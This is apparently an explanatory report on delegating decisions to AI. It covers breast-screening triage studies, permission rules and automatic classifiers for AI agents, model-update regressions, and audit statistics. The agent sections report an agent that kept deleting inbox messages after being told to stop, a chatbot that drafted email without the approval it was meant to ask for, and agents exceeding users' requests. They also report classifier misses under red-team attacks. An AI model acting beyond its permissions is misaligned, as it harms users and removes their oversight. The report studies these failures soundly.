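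The researchers chose the thresholds using German screening records kept separate from the training data. In their main setting, they set the lower threshold so that the AI would wrongly clear 3% of cancers and the upper one so that it would wrongly flag 2% of normal examinations. They then tested the arrangement on records from two other screening sites, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

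| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations the AI clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, clearing the most | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, clearing the fewest | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the cases where it was confident, so the main setting did better than either alone. Having the AI clear examinations can only lower sensitivity, but overall sensitivity rose because the safety net caught more cancers that the individual radiologist had missed than the AI wrongly cleared.

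The study used one radiologist as its comparison, whereas German practice uses two. The records included only cancers that double reading had found, so the simulation couldn't show an improvement on double reading. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net alert. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

PRAIM, a much larger study, then used Vara's system in routine German screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read all of them. If a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious and the AI rated it highly suspicious, a safety net alert showed the radiologist the suspicious area. Alerts that radiologists accepted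 led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI support, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7, and recall rates were about the same. But PRAIM wasn't randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it for examinations tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers corrected for it in their analysis. Their checks support the correction, but it is still less convincing than random assignment.

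Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal and found 20 cancers among them.

Norwegian records allow similar estimates. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives the AI scores of 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a later study of 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography. The table shows how many of the cancers found at screening would be missed if the AI alone cleared low-risk examinations.

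| Data | Type of evidence | Share cleared | Share of cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,000 women | Later analysis of trial data | 76% | 2.5% |
| PRAIM, with the AI viewer | Observational | 59% | 1.2% |
| PRAIM, without it | Observational | 53% | 2.1% |
| Norway, mammography (scores 1–7) | Retrospective | 73% of women without cancer | 2.7% |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | Retrospective | About 70% of readings | 2.7% |

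A "normal" tag may make readers less careful. Among examinations the AI tagged normal in PRAIM, readers without the AI viewer found 0.23 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.13 for those using it. However, the counts are small (25 and 20 cancers), and radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference.

In the Norwegian mammography data, 36% of interval cancers also scored 1 to 7. Screening had already missed these cancers, and clearing those examinations automatically would have missed them too.

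A trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested automatic clearing prospectively. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the researchers planned for people to read only examinations with a Transpara score above 7, and expected to cut the workload by more than half. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

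This reduced the workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. There were about seven more recalls for each additional cancer, whereas MASAI had 83 more recalls for 76 additional cancers. The detection rate is a net figure, so cancers found with AI support could hide others that the AI wrongly cleared.

The Córdoba trial wasn't randomized. It compared the AI arrangement with standard double reading of the same examinations, so human readers presumably still protected the women whose examinations the AI cleared. The trial is good evidence on detection and workload, but not on what happens when a program relies on the AI alone. The researchers call for more work on the legal and safety questions.

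### The rule or the marks

In the MASAI trial, most examinations had one reader instead of two. Readers saw a risk score and marks on suspicious areas, and were told to recall most of the highest-risk women. Any of these changes could have affected the results.

Removing a reader explains the reduced workload but can hardly explain the additional cancers, unless the remaining reader became more careful. The information the AI gave readers is a more likely cause. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers through the effect of case mix described earlier. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was common.

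*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate study in Córdoba that added AI support to full double reading, with no rule for removing readers. According to Hernström and colleagues' summary of the mammography results, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison group came from earlier years, but a large gain without any sorting rule suggests that the AI's information was responsible.

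Studies that initially hid the AI's findings from radiologists also suggest that seeing them helps detect cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, couldn't see the AI's results when they read the images. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, compared with a 29% increase in MASAI. But ScreenTrustCAD also used different software, and every examination was effectively read both ways, so the gap can't be attributed only to whether radiologists saw the AI's marks.

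Radiologists' experience with the AI may also matter. MASAI's detection gain rose from 20% in the analysis of the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system and came to trust it more, though chance could also explain the increase. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could eventually become over-reliance.

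These results don't show whether a conditional rule is better than a fixed division of work between people and AI. MASAI compared a conditional rule with double reading without AI. ScreenTrustCAD's arrangement, in which one radiologist and the AI read every examination, is a fixed division, and it would cut initial readings by about half, slightly more than MASAI's rule. To isolate the rule's effect, a trial would have to give both groups the same AI scores and marks and vary only which examinations get a second human reader.

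The next very large trial, EDITH, tests a fixed allocation. It covers 30 sites and tests whether AI can replace the second human reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). EDITH should produce much better evidence on replacing a reader, but any comparison with MASAI will still be between different countries and programs.

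### Other scanners, countries and tasks

MASAI used one make of scanner, one AI system and one reading center, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Even in this single setting, only 7.2% of examinations received a score of 10, although the manufacturer had calibrated the scores so that about 10% would. A program that hires enough second readers for 10% of its examinations could therefore have too few, or too many, as it would have had in Sweden.

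PRAIM's evidence is broader, covering 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers. The results of Leibig and colleagues' simulation also held at the two sites that hadn't contributed training data. But in the Córdoba trial, detection and recalls increased with ordinary mammography and stayed about the same with tomosynthesis. The workload fell by a similar amount with both.

A software update can also change what a score means. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one. A rule that sends cases that score 10 to two readers would therefore cover different women after the update.

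The benefit also depends on existing practice. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so MASAI's rule would add readings instead of saving them. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards. In Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an AI radiology company, points out that India has no organized national screening program and its equipment and image quality vary widely. He argues that an AI would need testing on the equipment Indian hospitals use.

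Breast screening may be unusually well suited to automatic clearing. Only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, so an AI that ranks examinations well can clear most of them while missing few cancers. If half of all cases needed action, as they might among disputed insurance claims, far fewer would be safe to clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for perceptual tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy. In open-ended diagnosis, which the review considers separately, a doctor has to combine many kinds of information into a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan, and a single risk score may not identify the cases that need a second opinion.

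## Permission rules for AI agents: allow, ask or never

An AI that scores mammograms leaves the next step to people, but an AI agent sends email, books travel, edits files and runs programs itself, often taking dozens of such actions in a single task. Each action it proposes is a case, and a permission rule covers a kind of action. An "allow" rule lets the agent act without supervision, an "ask" rule makes it wait until a person approves that instance, and a "never" rule blocks the action.

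Allow rules define the delegated region, and ask rules send actions to a person, just as the insurer's default sent large claims to staff. The insurer had no equivalent of "never" because every claim needed a decision, whereas an agent's action can be blocked altogether.

Like the insurer's rules, permission rules also need an order of precedence and a means of enforcement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents both for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Deny rules (the product's name for "never") come first, then ask rules, then allow rules. If a company denies every command that touches its cloud storage, an employee can't make an exception for a harmless one by adding a more specific allow rule. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running a command that no rule covers, unless it belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands.

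The program, not the model, enforces these rules, which is safer than relying on the model to follow instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Twenty-one proposals and five products

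Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let each user have their own permissions, and tried five commercial agents, in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They left out systems that apply one policy to everyone. Under such a policy, a developer might let an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who never wants the details sent.

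They sorted the proposals by how users specify a rule, how the system derives an internal policy from it, and how the system enforces that policy. Some proposals count more than once in the table.

| Step | Method | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Ordinary language | 6 |
| | A choice from fixed options | 5 |
| | Security labels, such as private or public | 3 |
| | Structured rules or program code | 3 |
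| | Users can't specify a rule | 5 |
| Derive | The user's rule exactly as given | 9 |
| | AI predicts the policy from the request or context | 7 |
| | AI translates the user's rule | 4 |
| | Ordinary software translates it | 2 |
| Enforce | Ordinary software checks each action | 12 |
| | AI judges each action, or writes the code that does | 7 |
| | The user decides each time | 3 |

It is easy to overlook how a rule is derived. If a user writes "don't contact clients at night", an AI may have to define "clients" and "night", and software will enforce a bad definition as reliably as a good one. If the AI predicts the whole policy, the user may never have stated a rule.

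Michael and Roesner found three common aims: little effort for the user, a formal specification, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgment. They write that no proposal achieves all three, although they list one system, FORGE, under each. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

The commercial agents were further from these aims. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner gave each agent limited access where they could, such as to a test email account or a folder. They then set it tasks and tried to revoke the access. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action under a permission and didn't let them approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. OpenAI's Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on, but only for all tools at once. In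 Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder from within the app.

The Claude chatbot offered three permission settings for tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes treated the user's request as approval, and the chatbot created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent this only by cutting off access to the tool. A draft does little harm, but if a model can skip asking, users don't get the rule they chose.

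Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or review by a model that users can't see into and may not control. They could only observe the products from outside, and the products have changed since.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan's experiment tested whether people without a software background are better protected if they write rules beforehand. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and travel planning. Eleven of its 18 actions were needed for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, posting publicly about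 the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approving each action:** the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automatic review:** a model had compared each action with the task beforehand. It allowed eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excess ones, to the participant.
- **Standing rules:** the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

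| | Approving each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review did (3.2 to 25.8). Nearly all necessary actions went ahead under every design, so a general reluctance to let the assistant act doesn't explain the difference.

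Yan corrected for six comparisons, because each added comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The difference from approving each action remained significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automatic review did not (p = 0.068). The data also did not support the preregistered predictions that standing rules would save time and match people's earlier preferences more closely. Standing rules cut prompts by about 40%, but writing them used up much of the time saved. The saving should grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

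### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 participants with standing rules wrote 140 of them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten, and 16 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The seven excess actions came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133, so 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

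People approved 67% of the excess actions they saw under standing rules, compared with 40% when approving each action and 46% with automatic review. Yan cautions that this comparison isn't quite fair, because a participant who chose "never" for spending money didn't see the insurance or the lounge pass. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the rate under standing rules is still 60% if blocked actions count as refusals and automatic ones as approvals.

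Fatigue doesn't seem to explain it either, because the people who faced the most prompts approved the smallest share of excess actions. Perhaps the people who wrote rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Among people approving each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport, which was outside the request but hardly harmful. Leaving out that call makes little difference to the gap. People approved 61% of the remaining excess actions they saw under standing rules and 32% when approving each action. Some participants also contradicted what they had said before the task about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. Ask rules led to 56 prompts for actions that the same person had said the assistant should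 never take, and people approved 24 of them.

A firmer rule could have helped in the private information category. Both actions in it were excess, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If everyone had chosen "never" for this category, the overall share of excess actions blocked would have risen from 39.6% to about 54%, roughly level with automatic review. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, though, and in other categories "never" blocked 11 necessary actions.

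The four categories were broad. Someone might let an assistant message a roommate but not post to the public, and a single rule for "sending or publishing" can't separate the two. Narrower categories might have led to fewer "ask" rules. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of people writing their own rules. Participants had no money or data of their own at risk, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Without them, the result was similar, a difference of 25.0 points from approving each action, but only 16 people remained in that group.

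Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, software could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. Practitioners' decisions also depended on the task and the environment, so someone who approves a command ten times in a test project may not want it to run unprompted on a live system.

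### Sorting tools into categories

Yan assigned each action in the experiment to its category by hand. A real agent may use hundreds of tools from different companies, some of which may spend money or delete files. Yan built software that uses a language model to identify which ones do, based on each tool's name, description and accepted inputs.

Three people labeled 120 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. Its label for a tool's main action matched the human label 90% of the time, but its full set of action labels matched for only 69% of the tools. A tool can have several effects, so a missing label could keep a rule from applying when it should.

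In a simulation on the labeled tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Sending the model's least confident classifications to the user reduced the misses to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%, and it couldn't catch mistakes the model was confident about. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five got different action labels on different runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

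### What people see when an agent asks

How well an ask rule works depends on what the prompt shows the person deciding. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called "report". The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the file contains raw invoice rows that the agent copied earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

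| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

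Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of organizing it around the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% credible interval that includes zero. The better decisions took about twice as long as decisions based on a short description. The extra time matters little for 12 requests, but for a programmer who gets 200 prompts a day, it would add almost an hour.

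### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without attention after too many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

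Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless and sensible, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a person might reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

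As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic says 5% allow any such command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote a very broad one. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" and then approved the requests, while many programmers seem to have grown tired of approving requests and chosen "allow". Neither group made much use of rules that separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

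People who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still supervise it closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, much as the trivia players muted an AI that was doing badly. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The study doesn't show whether they interrupted in time to prevent harm.

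### Automatic review compared with people

Anthropic offers auto mode as an alternative to constant permission prompts. In this mode, a model called a classifier judges whether the agent's proposed actions are safe or dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans starting August 14, 2026, and in October it announced a similar change for most Claude apps.

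Auto mode combines written rules with the classifier. Deny and ask rules still apply, and so do narrow allow rules, such as one for running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Routine steps such as editing the project's own files don't need review, and the classifier judges most of the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

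Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports earlier tests in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases in the second test, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks the agent to tidy a code submission, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

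The company later compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode did alone.

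The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the early figure is already very low, so fatigue can't be the only problem. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and they may have cared more about finishing the task. Yan's participants blocked 60% of excess actions when they had to approve each action, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt. Bad requests made up more than a third of the prompts in both studies, which probably kept people alert. The wording and participants also differed.

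Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. Its comparison is good evidence that a classifier beats people who click through prompts with nothing at stake, but not that it beats an engineer carefully checking a change to a system they are responsible for. The 89% figure also leaves out harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of wrongful blocks in the earlier test suggests that overblocking wasn't a serious problem.

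Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These were real projects, but users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions produced 100 flags and 10,000 auto mode sessions produced 300. Then 6.3% would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% would mean about seven in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged, or how many of the manual sessions ran under broad allow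 rules, which let commands run without a prompt.

Outside testers have found gaps in automatic review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Yan cites AmPermBench, a separate stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. In that test, automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond those requests.

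### Saving people's attention for high stakes

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does less damage. A "never" rule enforced by ordinary software similarly limits the damage an agent can do.

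Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It said in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully.

People have time to review actions carefully if the rules reserve review for few enough of them. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If an organization's agents take 10,000 actions a week and the same share applies, approving every action would take about 45 hours at 16 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' plainest prompt. Approving only the 80 irreversible actions would take about 44 minutes at 33 seconds each with the most informative prompt.

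The organization would also have to recognize those 80 actions, and a model like Yan's would probably miss some of them. The organization could instead have someone label the tools that pay, publish or delete, and require approval for any tool that nobody has labeled yet.

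## Keeping a rule valid as cases and models change

Any delegation rule can go out of date without a change to its wording. The permit office's rule, "if the application is a renewal, the AI decides", made sense when the AI got 97% of the 6,000 renewals right, but it could stop making sense if the cases, the model or people's behavior changes. Labels on an agent's tools also need updating, for example when a vendor adds a delete function to a tool that could previously only read files.

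Suppose the city starts issuing permits for cargo bikes, and a year later 600 of the 6,000 renewals are for them. If the AI gets only 80% of those right, its mistakes on renewals rise from 180 to 282. This change in the mix of cases is a distribution shift, like the move from Wikipedia to Reddit comments in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

Applicants may also change their answers because of the rule. Suppose 100 first-time applicants with weak cases learn to tick "renewal" to send their cases to the AI, and it gets 50 of them wrong. Staff would have got about ten wrong. These applicants choose the AI because it handles their cases badly, so their number will probably grow. Checking each application against the register of existing permits would stop most of these false renewals.

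A model update is harder to recognize as a problem, because it can look like an improvement.

### When a more accurate model makes results worse

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how updating an AI affects people who have learned when to trust it. In the user study, also described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), workers and an AI called Marvin labeled objects as defective or not, and the workers gradually learned which objects Marvin got wrong. An update that made Marvin more accurate improved the team's results if its errors did not move to new kinds of objects. If they did move, teams did worse than with no update, despite Marvin's higher accuracy, until they had relearned when to trust it.

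A written rule doesn't adjust when the AI changes. Suppose an update raises the overall accuracy of the permit office's AI from 90% to 92%. Its accuracy rises from 79.5% to 90.5% on new applications but falls from 97% to 93% on renewals. Because the rule gives the AI only renewals, the update makes the office's results worse. The office's total mistakes rise from 560 to 800, as many as if staff decided every case.

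Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed penalizing new errors during training, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a later method and notes that new errors can appear even on cases where the old model was confident and correct. An office that rents its AI can't use either method, because it can't retrain the model.

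Newer measurements suggest that language models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from about 58% to 37%.

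Judgments that the old model got right and the new one got wrong appear to make up 28.0% of all judgments, which would be nearly half of those the old model got right. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct judgments, but that share must be larger, because keeping 72% of them would have left agreement at about 42%, higher than it was. By the same reading, judgments that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite got wrong and its predecessor got right made up 5.7% of the total, even though the newer model agreed with people more often overall. For the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8, the figure was 2.3%.

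Exact agreement on a four-point scale is a strict test, and many of the new errors may be only one grade off. The result also depended on the instructions, since GPT-5 Mini agreed with people *more* often than GPT-4o Mini did when the models graded passages against a list of questions. An organization therefore has to test an update on its own instructions and cases rather than rely on someone else's test.

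It would help to know which answers an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of small open-weight models and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions helped more often on hard math and code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on a coding test with 164 problems, or about three problems, and they had picked the signal after seeing the results.

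Updating a model can also change which cases a confidence threshold sends to people. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) tries to keep those cases the same when one model replaces another.

### What nobody records once the AI decides

The missing records that make routers hard to train also make it hard to notice when a rule is no longer valid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit and content moderation.

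Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals. If the insurer's AI began wrongly paying 400 small claims a week instead of 200, the number of appeals would stay the same, and a manager who watched only appeals would miss the increase.

A person who supervises an AI can have similar trouble. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision maker, such as a doctor who gets a machine's advice on whether to do a biopsy. The doctor makes the best choice she can for each patient, given her current belief about the machine. She learns whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy, so when she overrules its recommendation to do one, her belief stays the same.

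De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under some conditions, a doctor never settles whether the machine is better than she is. She keeps considering its advice but regularly overrules it, however many patients she sees. Under other conditions, she may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, presents this as an alternative to the usual explanation that people overrule algorithms because they distrust them. The school reports that Gurkan recommends continually taking the machine's advice into account. That alone wouldn't be enough, because a doctor who skips a biopsy on the machine's advice also doesn't learn whether the advice was right.

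The argument is theoretical and assumes that the doctor never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. It also applies less where outcomes become known anyway. Cancer registries, for example, record cancers that screening missed, but a permit office has no such registry.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows how a system can fail to collect the labels it needs. In the paper's model, an AI decides whether to keep each post, whether to send it to reviewers, and which waiting post they see next. The AI learns only from reviewed posts, and it learns late when the queue is long. In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay up 96 times longer, so reviewing one prevents more harm, and the text queue is always longer. Reviewers therefore almost certainly never see a video, and the AI, which has no evidence about videos, keeps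 them all.

The remedy is a second queue for kinds of posts the AI is still unsure about. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. In a simulation, the AI soon learned from these reviews that videos were mostly harmful, while reviewers never saw a video under the original method. But Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and that each kind of post stays equally harmful over time. Once the AI is confident about videos, they rarely enter the second queue, so a later change in how harmful they are may go unnoticed there.

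### How much a random audit can show

The most direct way to replace missing labels is to check a random sample of the AI's decisions. If 200 checks find ten mistakes, measured accuracy is 95%, and the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of checks)

The margin of error is 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 92% and 98%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

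For a sample with no mistakes, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. A better method is to find the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. A hundred checks without a mistake are therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, or 180 mistakes in 6,000 renewals.

| Checks | Margin at 95% accuracy | Error rate still possible after no mistakes | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 mistake |
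|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 points | 5.8% | 5% |
| 100 | ±4.3 points | 3.0% | 10% |
| 200 | ±3.0 points | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | ±0.8 points | 0.1% | 95% |

If each check takes two minutes, 200 checks take less than seven hours, but 3,000 take 100 hours, which is half the time the permit office's rule saves on 10,000 applications.

Random audits are a poor defense against rare, costly mistakes. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 mistake that staff would have avoided. That averages $20 a renewal, while delegating a renewal saves only $1.80. Yet an audit of 200 renewals would have an 82% chance of finding none of these mistakes. Even at one in 10,000, the mistakes would still cost $2 a renewal, and ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 checks with no mistakes found. Limiting what the AI can do, as the insurer's $200 rule does, offers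 better protection here.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that, at a 5% failure rate, 14 random audits give a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, 45 give a 90% chance and 90 give a 99% chance. For rarer failures, the paper recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit, while keeping some audits random so that trends can still be measured.

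Audits can also miss errors in small groups of cases. An audit of 200 renewals would include only about three of the 100 disguised first-time applications. An office that checks 20 cases under each of ten rules could find no mistakes under one rule even if that rule's error rate is 14%. The office could check more cases from each small region, but a region with 40 cases a month would take five months to produce 200, and the model may have changed by then.

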